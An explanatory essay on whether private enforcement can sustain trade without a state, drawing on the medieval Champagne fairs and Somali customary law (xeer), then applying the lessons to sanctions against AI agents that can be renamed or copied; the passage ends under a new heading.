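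The fairs took place six times a year in four towns. Each lasted about six weeks, so they formed an almost continuous market. The counts of Champagne, who governed with little interference from France until 1285, drew large revenues from the fairs. The counts ran four tiers of courts, from village courts up to a high court that heard appeals, and by the 1170s they had also appointed officials called fair-wardens. By the 1220s, the wardens were holding a court throughout each fair, where merchants could register contracts and creditors could complain. By the 1260s, the wardens, whom the 1990 paper calls "private judges", could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people.

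Foreign merchants could also go to the courts of the fair towns or the Church. A priory in Provins had jurisdiction for the first week of the autumn fair, and merchants brought it so many cases that it usually sat until midnight on the last day. Edwards and Ogilvie think competition among the courts encouraged them to judge fairly. The fairs were polycentric, but all these courts belonged to public authorities.

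When a debtor went home, the wardens could ask the authorities there to make him pay. After at least three letters, they could threaten to ban every merchant under the uncooperative court's jurisdiction from the fairs. When the mayor of London decided in about 1300 that a Florentine in his city owed nothing, the wardens threatened the merchants of London, not those of Florence. Such threats had mixed results. The Florentine authorities, for example, once replied that they were too busy to deal with an unpaid debt.

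Edwards and Ogilvie find no evidence that the wardens used the bans to enforce merchants' contracts before about 1260, when the fairs had already dominated European trade for 80 years. They offer a simpler explanation of why debtors paid in those years. A debtor who returned to Champagne would face courts that could compel him to pay, and the fairs were too profitable for him to stay away for good.

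This is very close to the model's condition for paying an award, that future trade must be worth more than the debt. The critics have replaced the private judge with a public one and kept the incentive. Milgrom and colleagues had also allowed that the judge "might be a local official or a private merchant". They wrote that the fair authorities jailed merchants caught cheating, but their model leaves out the jail. Champagne is therefore some evidence that the prospect of exclusion can make absent debtors pay, but it cannot show that exclusion would have been enough without the courts' power over anyone who came back.

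### Why the fairs declined

Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285, and the fairs continued to thrive at first. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs then fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 in about 1310. New taxes introduced between 1292 and 1296 may have inflated the peak, but other records also point to a decline. Traffic through a toll station on one of the main routes from Italy fell from 17.2 bales of goods a day in 1286 to 11.6 a day over nearly three years from late 1294.

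Edwards and Ogilvie blame the crown for the fairs' decline. In 1291 it arrested Italian merchants and freed them only when they agreed to pay large sums. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested all the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. From 1303 the crown banned exports of wool and undyed cloth. Wars across Europe later made the decline irreversible.

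The contrast between the two regimes resembles the model's treatment of bribes. The counts depended on income from the fairs, much as the judge depends on his fees, so they had reason to treat foreign merchants well. Philip IV of France had a war to fight and seems to have valued the merchants' goods more than their future visits. A judge with the power to compel can collect from a debtor who would rather leave the market, but he can also rob honest traders, and the loss of their business may not be enough to stop him.

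### Whether merchants shared one law

In the traditional story, the law merchant was also a single body of custom that merchants followed across Europe. Kadens compared this claim with evidence of how medieval trade worked in *The Medieval Law Merchant* (2015). She argues that commerce left little room for a specialised law and that merchants had little need for one, partly because they already had a well-developed trading infrastructure. She concludes that the law merchant described by advocates of private ordering "did not exist".

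Other legal historians have reached similar conclusions. Sachs (2002), in *The ‘Law Merchant’ and the Fair Court of St. Ives*, studied who held authority over a supposed merchant court in England. In the later, published version, he found that merchants there operated largely under local public authority and that commercial customs differed from one fair or town to another. Edwards and Ogilvie found that cases in Champagne could pass through several levels of appeal and that some took years, although the wardens referred in 1299 to the "good and hasty law" of the fairs.

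*The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis* (Dyble 2025) adds that the term appears in medieval England but not on the Continent. In English sources it refers almost exclusively to special procedures, such as faster hearings, and rarely to rules about what merchants owed one another. Historians also doubt that custom could have been uniform, because people usually define a custom after the fact and in terms of local practice.

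Dyble's main contribution is to separate two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, merchants had a truly international customary law, independent of territorial states. Dyble traces this version to the jurist Clive Schmitthoff, who was trying in the early 1960s to bridge the Cold War divide in trade law and wanted a precedent that did not look like a Western invention. In the soft version, merchant law was only largely customary and much the same everywhere in its main principles. This version is older and goes back to William Mitchell, who wrote a prize essay on the subject as a Cambridge undergraduate.

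Critics have mostly attacked the strong version, which is easier to attack because a defender of the soft version can accept any number of local differences and call them minor. Dyble cites an American law professor who in 1936 praised the medieval law merchant for having only "minor differences", then complained of "fundamental" ones between modern national laws, such as whether a buyer owns goods before delivery. The professor did not explain why differences of this kind had once been minor.

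The soft version is partly true. Merchants created new legal principles, some contrary to Roman law, that spread across borders. One example is protection for people who buy goods in good faith. But Dyble points out that this happened slowly and was still unfinished in the sixteenth century, so it doesn't show that a complete system existed at any particular time.

He also suggests asking what merchant law was supposed to be autonomous from. Mitchell meant English common law and Roman law, Schmitthoff meant the law of territorial states, and Benson means the state in any form. A merchant custom that departed from Roman law but relied on a count's jailers for enforcement would count as autonomous for Mitchell but not for Benson.

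The model needs only one judge who can tell whether a trader cheated, so it does not depend on a uniform law. Kadens's argument about custom therefore weakens it less than the evidence from Champagne about who did the enforcing does.

### Leeson's answer to the critics

In *One More Time With Feeling*, Leeson argues that the evidence contradicts three objections. The first is that international trade was too small until recently for the medieval law merchant to matter. The second is that private arbitration always takes place in the "shadow of the state", because state courts enforced merchants' contracts in the past and governments enforce private arbitrators' awards today. The third is that the law merchant is a "myth".

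Leeson presents the "myth" objection as the claim that the law merchant plays little or no part in settling international trade disputes today. He may be right that it plays a part, but that would not answer Kadens, who is writing about the Middle Ages.

Leeson and Smith argue that the early law merchant relied entirely on private judgment and enforcement. Edwards and Ogilvie's evidence contradicts this for Europe's leading fairs. Leeson and Smith's claim may hold better elsewhere, but Masten and Prüfer, who are sympathetic to the idea of merchant courts, found "surprisingly thin" documentary support for the view that merchants enforced the courts' decisions through ostracism. They add that the threat of ostracism may have worked so well that merchants rarely had to carry it out, but a lack of records cannot confirm that.

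Modern trade associations offer Leeson better support. Drahozal, in *Private Ordering and International Commercial Arbitration*, summarises Bernstein's studies of associations that appoint arbitrators from their own industry. Members typically comply with the awards because they could otherwise face sanctions such as expulsion. These real associations are close to the system in the model, but their members also live under governments that protect their property and persons. Their experience is therefore good evidence that exclusion can enforce an award, but much weaker evidence that it could do so without a state.

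### Why public courts took over

Both sides agree that state courts eventually handled most commercial disputes. Milgrom and colleagues attribute this to cost. Under their system, every trader pays for a query in every round. A state that can seize a debtor's property makes these queries unnecessary. The saving grows with the volume of trade, provided that the state's courts are not much more expensive or corrupt.

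Others think that states took over enforcement once they became strong enough. Masten and Prüfer doubt this, because states could have enforced merchants' contracts long before they did. Royal courts in twelfth-century England dealt with property and crime but chose not to enforce private agreements.

Their own explanation is based on what merchants traded and with whom. In their model, gossip protects modest deals between people who know of each other. Courts can protect valuable deals between strangers, but they are little use for small deals because the damages would not cover the cost of suing.

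From about 1180, shipbuilders made larger and safer vessels. The biggest cargo ships had carried less than 75 tons in the early Middle Ages, but by 1600 they could carry at least 500 tons in northern Europe and more than 1,000 in the Mediterranean. These ships let merchants profit from carrying grain, timber and stone to many more ports, and more of their best opportunities were outside the community where gossip protected them. As merchants turned to courts for those deals, boycotts became somewhat less effective.

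Masten and Prüfer support this by comparing Europe with Asia. Large, unified empires ruled much of China and India while European governments were weak and fragmented, yet merchant institutions lasted longer in Asia. If state power were the deciding factor, public courts should have displaced them there first. Masten and Prüfer point out that more Asian trade had to go overland and that ships stayed smaller, with typical Chinese vessels carrying 20 to 200 tons in the late sixteenth century. The range of goods and ports changed less, so merchants had less need of courts.

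Edwards and Ogilvie report evidence that fits this account badly. The land route from Venice to Bruges was only about a fifth as long as the sea route, and moving trade from land to sea in the fourteenth century raised transport costs. Merchants switched because war had made the roads dangerous and expensive. This evidence covers trade between Italy and north-western Europe, so moving grain or timber by sea could still have been cheaper elsewhere.

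A bigger difficulty is that if public officials already ran the courts in Champagne, Europe's leading market, in the twelfth century, merchants there had no private system to abandon. Masten and Prüfer accept that the line between merchant and public courts was blurred, and they describe the law merchant only as closer to the community end of a range. Their theory then explains a smaller, more gradual shift than the one in the usual story.

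Merchants sometimes kept judging disputes after states took charge of enforcement. Lemercier, in *How do businesspeople like their courts*, notes that France's lay-judged commercial courts survived the Revolution and thrived in the nineteenth century. One court can combine merchants' knowledge of the trade with the state's power to collect.

### What survives if the history is wrong

Milgrom and colleagues call their model "a stylization, not set in a particular locality at a particular date". It proves that a system of private judges is possible, in the sense that no trader gains by breaking the rules while everyone else keeps them. It doesn't prove that medieval merchants or anyone else ever used one, or that a market left to itself would arrive at one. Universal cheating is also an equilibrium, because no trader gains by querying the judge or paying his awards if nobody else does.

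The model is attractive for AI agents because software could make queries very cheap, which in the example would lower the required δ from 2/3 towards 1/2. Cheap queries would not help if the judge could not tell good work from bad at a reasonable cost, or if an agent with an unpaid judgment could come back under a new name.

The model also assumes that everyone consults the same record. Milgrom and colleagues admit that it does not explain how news of a merchant's dishonesty travelled between trading centres. They suggest that this problem favoured the largest fair, in Champagne, because a merchant could cheat at a smaller one and return there with his rights intact. A similar advantage might lead agents to converge on one dominant record-keeper. That record-keeper could shut any agent out of the market without using force, and in the model only the prospect of losing fees keeps it honest.

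## Groups that answer for their members: Somali customary law before and after 1991

In the merchant model, a judge who cannot force payment cannot award more than a cheat's future trade is worth. That limit may not matter much in a dispute over bad cloth, but compensation for a killing could exceed everything the killer owns or will ever earn. Under Somali customary law, a man's kin owe such a debt along with him.

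The rule is part of xeer, the customary law that Somali elders apply, which consists of precedents and agreements between clans. The general principle is collective liability, which means that a whole group must pay for any member's wrong. The fair-wardens of Champagne used a version of it when they threatened all of London's merchants over one man's debt.

### What collective liability changes

Suppose a herder who owns $1,000 worth of animals kills someone and owes $40,000. If he alone is liable, the victim's family can recover at most $1,000. A larger award would not deter him any better, because he cannot lose more than he has. If more than a thousand men are liable with him, the family can collect the full amount, and most of those men lose very little.

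The $40,000 figure comes from *Reforming Somali Customary Justice* (Peterson and Zaki, 2023), which reports a survey of 408 clan elders in Somalia and in Somaliland, the self-declared state in the north-west. It is the approximate value of 80 camels, Peterson and Zaki's example of compensation for a homicide. The elders put the average paying group at about 1,200 men. They also estimated how a group divides such a debt, and the table uses their median answers.

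| Who pays | Share | Total | Cost per man |
|---|---|---|---|
| The killer | 20% | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| His close family, such as brothers and uncles | 15% | $6,000 | $600, if there are ten of them |
| The rest of the group | 65% | $26,000 | About $22 |

Collective liability also gives relatives a reason to restrain a violent man before he kills anyone, but that reason is much stronger for close relatives than for distant ones. A brother who stands to lose $600 may well intervene, but a distant cousin who stands to lose $22 probably won't, since confronting the man could be dangerous and almost all the savings would go to other people. Peterson and Zaki also doubt that such a small payment leads members to police one another. If anyone does, it is more likely to be the close family and the elders who have to collect the money.

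A smaller group would have more reason to police its members but might be unable to pay. If no distant relative could spare more than $100, the group would need at least 260 of them to raise $26,000. Each would then have more than four times as much at stake, but a second killing soon afterwards could ruin them all. Peterson and Zaki report that groups often split over internal quarrels, but that the prospect of raising compensation for a killing holds them together.

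Sharing the debt also makes killing cheaper for a man who could afford the full $40,000, because he pays only $8,000 of it. Collective liability is therefore most useful where wrongdoers are poor and their relatives can control them better than outsiders could. It also requires that outsiders know which group a stranger belongs to, and that he cannot leave it when a debt falls due. These conditions are hard to meet for AI agents that can take new names.

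### The groups that pay

Somalis trace descent through the male line, and each man belongs to a series of nested groups. Gundel, in *The predicament of the ‘Oday’*, lists them from largest to smallest as the clan-family, the clan, the sub-clan, the primary lineage and the group that pays compensation together. People call this last group a diya or mag group, after the Arabic and Somali words for compensation. A man usually describes himself as a member of his primary lineage, which goes back six to ten generations. This structure fits the nomadic herders better than the farmers of the south or the minorities of Bantu and Arab descent.

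All clans share some principles of xeer, such as collective payment and a duty to spare women, children, the elderly and guests in war. Neighbouring clans negotiate their own agreements, which can cover wells and pasture as well as penalties. Nobody has fully codified xeer. Elders work from precedents, and *Stateless Justice in Somalia* (Le Sage, 2005) reports that well-known proverbs preserve these precedents and stop elders from inventing new ones.

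Any adult man can in theory be an elder, but according to the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources, clans select representatives for attributes such as age, wealth and skill at public speaking.

### How elders handle a killing

Le Sage describes what is supposed to happen when a man from one diya group kills a man from another in a quarrel. Either clan, or a neutral one, sends a delegation of elders to stop the dispute from spreading and prepare for a hearing. The victim's clan investigates the death and assesses the harm before presenting its case.

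A panel of elders then judges the case. It usually includes men from both clans and may include men from a neutral third clan. Women cannot sit on any panel. Close relatives of the parties are also excluded, as is anyone who has a grievance against either side or has already judged the case.

The hearing can be mediated or adversarial. In mediation, the elders set aside the prescribed penalty and look for a settlement that satisfies both sides. In an adversarial hearing, they apply the rules strictly and one side wins outright. Clans mostly reserve this form for the most serious crimes and for repeat offenders. A victim's clan usually gets less from mediation but often prefers it, because the other side is more likely to accept the result and pay quickly.

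Both sides present their case in public, usually under a tree, and can call and cross-examine witnesses. One man memorises the arguments and repeats them for the judges. After the judges announce a decision, each clan confers for a few minutes, then accepts it or asks to "choose another tree", which means a new hearing with different judges. A case can have up to three hearings.

The standard award is 100 camels for killing a man and 50 for killing a woman. When the victim is a man, his household gets only about a dozen camels, paid at once, and his closest relatives get about two dozen. His wider diya group receives the remaining 60 or so over an agreed period. A diya group is therefore a kind of mutual insurance, in which members pay when one of them kills someone and receive a share when one of them is killed.

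### How elders handle a robbery

Suppose someone robs a shop, one of the cases Peterson and Zaki put to elders. An elder from the shopkeeper's group acts as his advocate, and the case would often go to a "small" hearing that leans towards mediation. If the shopkeeper's and thief's groups have an agreement, the judges can look up how elders settled earlier thefts between them and set compensation accordingly. Compensation is usually much lower for a theft than for a killing, so a smaller circle of the thief's relatives may be enough to pay it.

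If there is no precedent, the judges have to reason their way to a new rule. The disputing groups may also have no agreement for the judges to start from. The elders in the survey said that more than a third of their recent cases were between groups that had no formal xeer with each other. Such cases have become more common as people move to cities and meet clans that their own clan never dealt with.

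### What makes a group pay

If the killer's group doesn't pay, the victim's clan may kill the killer or another member of his clan, and a cycle of revenge can follow. According to Peterson and Zaki, the avengers typically target prominent men. A prominent man therefore has much more than $22 at stake when his group decides whether to pay.

Le Sage also lists milder means of enforcement, including respect for the judges, community pressure and extra penalties for people who ignore a ruling. Conciliation Resources emphasizes respect for authority and social pressure. Peterson and Zaki write that the threat of violence is the only means of enforcement, but they also note that people frequently threaten to bring in the state when a group is slow to pay.

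These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Le Sage limits the milder pressures to clans of roughly equal standing. A militarily strong clan can openly refuse to pay a weak one. Respect and social pressure may settle most disputes between equals, but a clan seems able to collect from an unwilling opponent only if it can fight.

Elders can also agree to restrain revenge. From mid-2003 the Danish Refugee Council brought together more than 100 elders and community leaders from five clans in the Togdheer region of Somaliland, and they changed the local xeer on revenge killing. A monitoring study reported that murder cases had fallen by 90 per cent after five months. The figure came from the project's own manager and covers a short period, so it is weak evidence of how much violence fell. The episode is better evidence that clans can change their rules by agreement without a legislature.

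### Whether kin restrain one another

The clearest case in Le Sage's account comes from Mogadishu, where militiamen from the Saad, a sub-clan of the Habr Gedir, held a checkpoint and robbed and attacked people. Their elders grew tired of paying compensation to other clans and agreed to let the forces of two Islamic courts remove the men. Collective liability should lead kin to act against their own members in this way, but here they had to rely on the courts' gunmen. The Saad and the courts then took over the checkpoint and reportedly spent the profits on setting up new courts.

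The survey suggests that elders start with gentler methods. Of the elders surveyed, 94 per cent thought it acceptable to ask a repeat offender's family to change his behaviour. A third knew of a case in the previous five years in which a group had refused to pay for a member, who went to prison instead. Only 14 per cent knew of a group that had expelled someone. Expulsion is difficult because the offender's brothers and cousins also belong to the group, and they may leave with him or refuse to pay the next time someone else needs help.

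Groups do discipline their members, but often with the help of a court or police force that can jail people. This evidence doesn't show how often relatives stop someone from committing a first crime. Such prevention would account for most of the value of collective liability and leave the least evidence.

### Xeer under Somali governments

Xeer operated alongside a state for decades before 1991, and governments altered it. According to Gundel, governments even introduced some of the elders' titles. An Egyptian administration introduced *aqil*, which the British later used, and Siad Barre's military government introduced *nabadoon* in the 1970s. Colonial and Somali governments also paid elders to help keep order, and Le Sage reports that many Somalis came to see these elders as corrupt.

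In 1968 the government set up an advisory council, which recommended replacing collective liability with personal responsibility, including the death penalty for capital crimes. Barre took power in a coup the following year and outlawed collective responsibility in 1971. The public resisted, officials could barely apply the ban in nomadic areas, and the government effectively dropped it in 1974. It then began to register and enforce settlements reached by elders.

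So Barre's officials could not easily replace xeer, but it had some support from the state between 1974 and 1991. The years after Barre's fall show how it worked without a national government.

### Welfare after the state collapsed

Rebel clans overthrew Barre in January 1991, and no national government replaced him. Civil war and drought killed about 300,000 people in the following year. Somaliland declared independence in 1991, and Puntland, in the north-east, set up its own administration in 1998. By the late 1990s fighting in the rest of the country had become sporadic, though several attempts to form a national government failed.

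In *Better off stateless*, Leeson (2007) compared 18 measures of welfare from the last years of Barre's government (1985–90) with figures from about 2000 to 2005. He judged that 14 had improved, two had worsened, one was unchanged and one was unclear. The table shows nine of the 18 measures.

| Measure | 1985–90 | 2000–05 | Leeson's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 46.0 years | 48.5 years | Improved |
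| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 | Improved |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 | Improved |
| People living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43% | Improved |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 | Improved |
| Access to water | 29% | 29% | Same |
| Income per person | $836 | $600 | Unclear |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% | Worse |
| School enrolment | 12.9% | 7.5% | Worse |

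His explanation is that Barre's government did more harm than good. It nationalised all land in 1975, made "gossip" a capital offence and printed so much money that savings became worthless. By the end of the 1980s it was spending less than 1 per cent of national income on economic and social services. Removing such a government could help people even if nothing good took its place.

The data are poor. Somalia had no statistical office, so Leeson had to combine estimates from UN agencies, the World Bank and the CIA for different years, including 1999 and 2006. In one entry, the share of babies with low birth weight falls from 16 per cent to 0.3 per cent, which is hard to believe because rich countries record several per cent. Three of the 14 improvements are in radios, televisions and telephones, which were becoming cheaper and more common in much of the world.

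The choice of years also helps Leeson's case. The comparison leaves out the famine and the worst of the civil war, and it ends before heavy fighting resumed in Mogadishu in 2006. Leeson acknowledges both omissions. He argues that the three worst disruptions of the stateless period came when someone tried hardest to establish a government, because each faction feared that a rival would control it. Even if those attempts caused much of the later violence, a stateless order that breaks down whenever someone tries to found a state is fragile, because someone will probably try again.

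Foreign money complicates the comparison in both periods. Leeson considers it unclear whether income really fell, partly because foreign aid had inflated the earlier figure. Aid equalled 58 per cent of national income in the mid-1980s and 9 per cent later. But by about 2000 Somalis abroad were sending home between $500 million and $1 billion a year, which raised the later figures in much the same way. Leeson replies that the state's collapse made these remittances possible, because Barre had criminalised an earlier system for sending them. This is partly persuasive, but war and repression also created much of the diaspora, and its members earned wages or drew welfare payments in countries with working states.

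To test whether Somalia would have improved anyway, Leeson compares it with three neighbours that had governments. Life expectancy rose 5 per cent in Somalia and fell more than 15 per cent in both Kenya and Djibouti. But Ethiopia did better than Somalia on life expectancy, infant mortality and sanitation. Ethiopia also lost a military dictatorship in 1991, but another government took over. Its record suggests that much of Somalia's gain may have come from losing a terrible government and not from having none, though one country can't prove this. In 2008, Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh compared Somalia with a wider group of African countries and found that it had improved relative to them since the state collapsed.

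The national figures include Somaliland and Puntland, which had their own administrations. Leeson regards these as "ultra-minimal states", if states at all, because they collected little tax and relied heavily on customary law. Access to water was 45 per cent in Somaliland compared with 29 per cent in Somalia as a whole, and access to sanitation was 47 per cent compared with 26. But Somaliland's maternal mortality was higher and its infant mortality about the same, so its better results cannot explain all of the national improvement.

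Leeson concludes only that Somalia did better without a state than under Barre, and he accepts that a limited, well-behaved government might do better still. He replies to critics that Somalia was unlikely to get one. Barre's predatory government is therefore a reasonable baseline for judging Somalia's options in 1991, but we can learn little from it about how a stateless order compares with an ordinary government. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of xeer, which was only one of many things that shaped Somali lives.

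### What kept trade going

Somalia's cattle trade with Kenya is the best-documented success. Annual sales at Garissa, the main market on the Kenyan side, rose from fewer than 25,000 animals in 1989 to more than 100,000 in 1998. Buyers there risk paying for stolen cattle, so brokers certify that an animal is not stolen and are liable if it turns out to be.

Brokers' fees were the same in 1988 and 1998, and lower on the Somali side of the border than on the Kenyan side. Leeson infers that theft had not increased, because brokers would have charged more if it had. Competition among brokers could also have held fees down, so the inference is reasonable but not certain.

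Money-transfer firms handled the remittances between relatives, who could not have relied on a Somali bank or court. Some of these firms expanded into deposits, travellers' cheques and small loans. Telephone companies formed partnerships with foreign firms such as Sprint and Telenor, and needed no licences to put up masts. Their taxes seldom exceeded 5 per cent, and security cost about another 5 per cent, or more in Mogadishu. Militias and hired guards protected markets, ports and convoys.

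The Somali shilling kept circulating without a central bank. By Leeson's calculation, it lost value against the dollar at an average of nearly 120 per cent a year between 1986 and 1990, but just over 6 per cent a year from 1991 to 2000. It became steadier because hardly anyone was printing new notes, and it lost value when a Mogadishu warlord and later the supporters of a new government had notes printed abroad.

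These achievements are better evidence for guarantors, guards and reputation than for xeer. Le Sage found that xeer barely recognised private property and lacked standards for commerce. In important business disputes, the parties often hired former judges and lawyers as arbitrators and agreed in advance to apply a mixture of state law, xeer and Islamic law. Elders or other businessmen acted as guarantors, promising to abide by the decision and help carry it out. Clan ties supported the result, but traders often used rules from outside xeer.

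### Strong clans, weak clans and women

A system in which clans negotiate and threaten each other favours clans that can fight. Peterson and Zaki asked elders about a man credibly accused of rape. Thirty-one per cent said he would be more likely to be found guilty if he came from a small clan with no local influence. The researchers gave another group of elders a list of factors that might affect a case, and about half said the clans' relative power would matter. Elders from powerful clans agreed with elders from weak ones, so resentment among weak clans alone doesn't explain the finding.

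The bias can also affect how elders count the dead. Le Sage describes a method they adopted for large militia clashes. If clan A killed 50 men from clan B, and B killed 75 from A, B would pay for the extra 25. This may be the only practical way to end such a conflict, but it cancels out 50 killings on each side, regardless of who committed them or the circumstances.

Women are in an even weaker position. They don't contribute to compensation, so they don't count as full members of a diya group, and men speak for them. The table shows the percentage of elders who said that a person could take part in a hearing.

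| Person | Attend | Give evidence | Hear the reasons for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male shop owner, after a theft | 65% | 72% | 77% |
| Female shop owner, after a theft | 39% | 46% | 68% |
| Woman who survived a sexual assault | 7% | 13% | 55% |
| Widow of a homicide victim | 13% | 14% | 64% |

More than four-fifths of elders thought a woman accused of murder would probably be unable to attend her own hearing. Some survivors of sexual assault told researchers that they had received only a fraction, or none, of the compensation paid for the crime. Le Sage reports that families often forced a woman to marry the man who raped her, which harmed her but made further violence between the clans less likely.

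These faults make xeer unfair, but it can still keep the peace. Leonard's *Recreating political order* credits lineage institutions with helping Somalis negotiate, build consensus and reduce violence between individuals. A weak clan that accepts a poor settlement may still be better off than one that fights and loses. But a rule can survive because the weak dare not challenge it, so its survival does not show that it protects them.

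### Militias, cities and Islamic courts

Xeer was hardest to enforce against militia leaders and bandits, who were armed and often rejected their own clans' authority. The civil war also left some clans owing more compensation for killings than almost any group could pay. Gundel describes how faction leaders split sub-clans into smaller units so that each would need a new elder, who would be loyal to the faction. This made it unclear which elders had authority. It also undermines collective liability, since a clan can answer for its members only if somebody can speak for the clan.

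City life weakened xeer too. An elder in the countryside might know everyone involved in a dispute, but an elder in Mogadishu often didn't know the people involved or what they had been doing elsewhere in the city. Neighbours there might come from clans that had no agreement with each other.

According to Le Sage, Islamic law had an advantage in the cities because it explicitly recognises private property and because almost all Somalis are Muslims and accept its jurisdiction. From the mid-1990s, clan elders, businessmen and faction leaders set up sharia courts with their own militias and prisons. After 1996, the courts' main backers in south Mogadishu were businessmen, including importers, food-aid transporters and owners of money-transfer firms, who wanted to stop paying protection money to warlords.

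These courts could use force, but they depended on the clans. Most tried only members of the sub-clan that had authorised them, or outsiders who accepted their jurisdiction, because acting against another clan without its elders' consent risked a fight. A clan could also withdraw its militia from a court at any time.

In one case, a doctor in Mogadishu removed a woman's uterus to save her life, after her family had formally agreed to the operation. When the family realized that she could have no more children, they took him to a court that answered to her powerful clan. The court ruled for the doctor, but the clan rejected the decision, summoned him again using xeer's principles of mediation, and fined him $2,000. He came from a smaller clan and paid because he feared for his life. Le Sage concludes that the choice of law in Somalia depended largely on which law suited the stronger party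 and which decision would keep the peace.

Few of the early courts lasted. A faction leader in north Mogadishu supported one in 1994 to control bandits. It made the area safer, but by July 1996 it had executed 11 people and ordered 30 amputations. The faction leader disbanded it by force that year when its chairman became too independent. Several clans supported a more moderate court in the town of Belet Weyne, which let the parties choose between sharia and traditional compensation. It closed in 1998 after outside militias arrived and it could no longer collect taxes to pay its own militia.

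Some neighbourhoods in Mogadishu hired guards instead. Under the standard plan, 300 households each paid 30,000 shillings a month (about $3), and 90 guards each earned 100,000. The guards locked an offender in a small cell beside a main road to shame his family and clan. They released a first-time offender to his relatives and elders, and took a repeat offender to a sharia court for imprisonment. Wages used up the full nine million shillings collected each month, which helps explain why the groups ran short of money to pay the courts for holding prisoners.

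Businessmen in Mogadishu paid for sharia courts to provide local security. By 2005 the city had 11 of these courts, and several had pooled some of their militias. An alliance of the courts gained control of the city in 2006 and became a contender for national power. The internationally backed transitional government, with Ethiopian help, drove the alliance out by early 2007.

### Xeer and state courts today

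Somalia now has a federal government, but many people, especially in rural areas, still lack access to state courts. *Governance Without Government in the Somali Territories* (Stremlau 2019) describes law as varying widely from one territory to another, with customary law, or xeer, still influential. Peterson and Zaki found that xeer remains the main way of settling disputes in much of the country.

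The two systems compete but also use each other. Le Sage reported that in Somaliland, relatives who had settled a homicide under xeer could get the accused released from a state court, whether or not the judge agreed. In the recent survey, by contrast, 72 per cent of elders said they would support refusing to pay for a repeat offender and letting the state arrest him. A victim's clan can also reject compensation and demand the penalty in the criminal code.

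The elders whom Gundel's team met said they needed a functioning government to enforce their xeer in the long run, so they don't seem to regard the absence of a state as an advantage. In the survey, 81 per cent at least somewhat supported replacing the agreements between pairs of clans with a single xeer for everyone, and even some dominant clans strongly supported it. A common code would help people who had moved to places where their own clan was weak.

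The survey gives a limited picture of the country. The elders came from a list built partly on the researchers' contacts, and only 17 per cent of those interviewed lived and worked mainly in rural areas. The survey also records what elders said would happen, not what happened in a sample of cases. But elders might be expected to flatter their own system, so their admissions about powerful clans and women are more credible.

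Somalia today is therefore closer to a polycentric order than to a stateless one. Even between 1991 and the formation of the federal government, clans, militias, Islamic courts and regional administrations all held some authority. Xeer persisted throughout, but there is no long, well-documented period in which it alone kept order across the country.

### Lineages and conflict across Africa

Somali clans are segmentary lineages, in which people trace descent through one line, branches of the family tree act as political units, and members must help their relatives in a dispute. If two distant cousins quarrel, each can call on everyone in his own branch. The Nuer have the same structure. Anthropologists long suspected that this structure turns small disputes into large conflicts. That is a worry for collective liability, because people who pay for their kin may also be expected to fight for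 them.

Moscona, Nunn and Robinson (2020), in *Segmentary Lineage Organization and Conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa*, tested this suspicion. They used older ethnographic studies to classify 145 ethnic groups, 74 with segmentary lineages and 71 without. They then counted violent political events in each group's traditional territory from 1997 to 2014, and found about twice as many in the territories of groups with segmentary lineages. The relationship remained similar after they allowed for differences between countries and for factors such as farmland, malaria and historical political centralisation.

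Some unmeasured difference could still explain the result, so they also looked at 68 pairs of neighbouring groups in which only one had segmentary lineages. They divided the land into 10-kilometre squares and compared those close to the border. Land and climate should be much the same on both sides, while the lineage system changes abruptly. Conflict was again higher on the segmentary side. Pairs of neighbours with the same lineage system but other differences showed no such jump.

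The pattern of violence fits the anthropologists' explanation. The link was stronger for retaliatory attacks than for other attacks, and it grew with the number of deaths. Lineage organisation had a large effect on how long conflicts lasted but only a small and unreliable one on how often new conflicts began, so these societies seem to have more trouble stopping fights than avoiding them.

The results do not show that collective compensation causes violence. Moscona and colleagues classified groups by kinship structure, not by whether members paid compensation for one another's wrongs, and their data cover political violence but not ordinary murders. Compensation might even reduce the bloodshed that lineage loyalties would otherwise cause. But in Somalia, the relatives who share a debt may also have to fight or become targets for revenge. A scheme for AI agents could separate these roles,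 since an insurance pool can pay for its members without fighting for them. The scheme would then need something other than fear of a feud to make the pool pay.

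## Lasting identity, and agents that can be copied or renamed

A Somali herder cannot change who his father was, so a victim's clan knows which diya group owes it compensation. AI agents have no such fixed tie. An operator can rename an agent, run a hundred copies of it or delete it, usually within minutes and at little cost.

When a person cheats, that same person has the bad reputation and owns the money that a court could take. With an AI agent, these can be separate, because a running copy of a language model cheats, a marketplace account has the record of it, and the proceeds are in the principal's bank account. Each kind of sanction depends on a different one of these three.

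| Sanction | What has to last | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Boycott | The record | The cheat opens a new account |
| Fine or damages | The payer | The account is empty, or nobody can find the principal |
| Shutdown or retraining | The actor | The operator has kept a copy |

No sanction can penalize anyone if the copy that cheated has stopped running, its account is out of use and nobody can trace the money. At least one of the copy, the account or the traceable money has to last, and it has to be something the cheat or its principal still values. Even a permanent bad record deters nobody if it is attached to an abandoned account.

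### The price of a fresh name

We can extend the earlier cheating game, in which traders have a new partner every round. Everyone hears about every breach, but a known cheat can now buy a new name at the start of the next round for a cost c, and other traders treat that name as if it had a clean record.

Cheating still gains a trader 1 at once. If there is another round, which has probability δ, he pays c and is back in good standing. Honesty is therefore at least as good as cheating when

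**δ × c ≥ 1**

At δ = 0.8, a new name must cost at least 1.25 to deter cheating. If news of a breach spreads only a quarter of the time, a cheater needs a new name a quarter as often, so the minimum cost rises to 5.

The price of a new name also limits how much a cheat can lose from a boycott. At δ = 0.8, a cheat who reaches the next round can expect five rounds including that one, so he would lose 5 by keeping his old name. If he can buy a new name for 2, he loses only 2, however strictly the other traders enforce the boycott.

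The price of a new name has to rise with the gain from cheating. If a lone cheat could gain 9 instead of 1 from a deal and δ were 0.9, a new name would have to cost 10. A registration fee set for small purchases would be too low to deter cheating on large ones.

### Why newcomers pay

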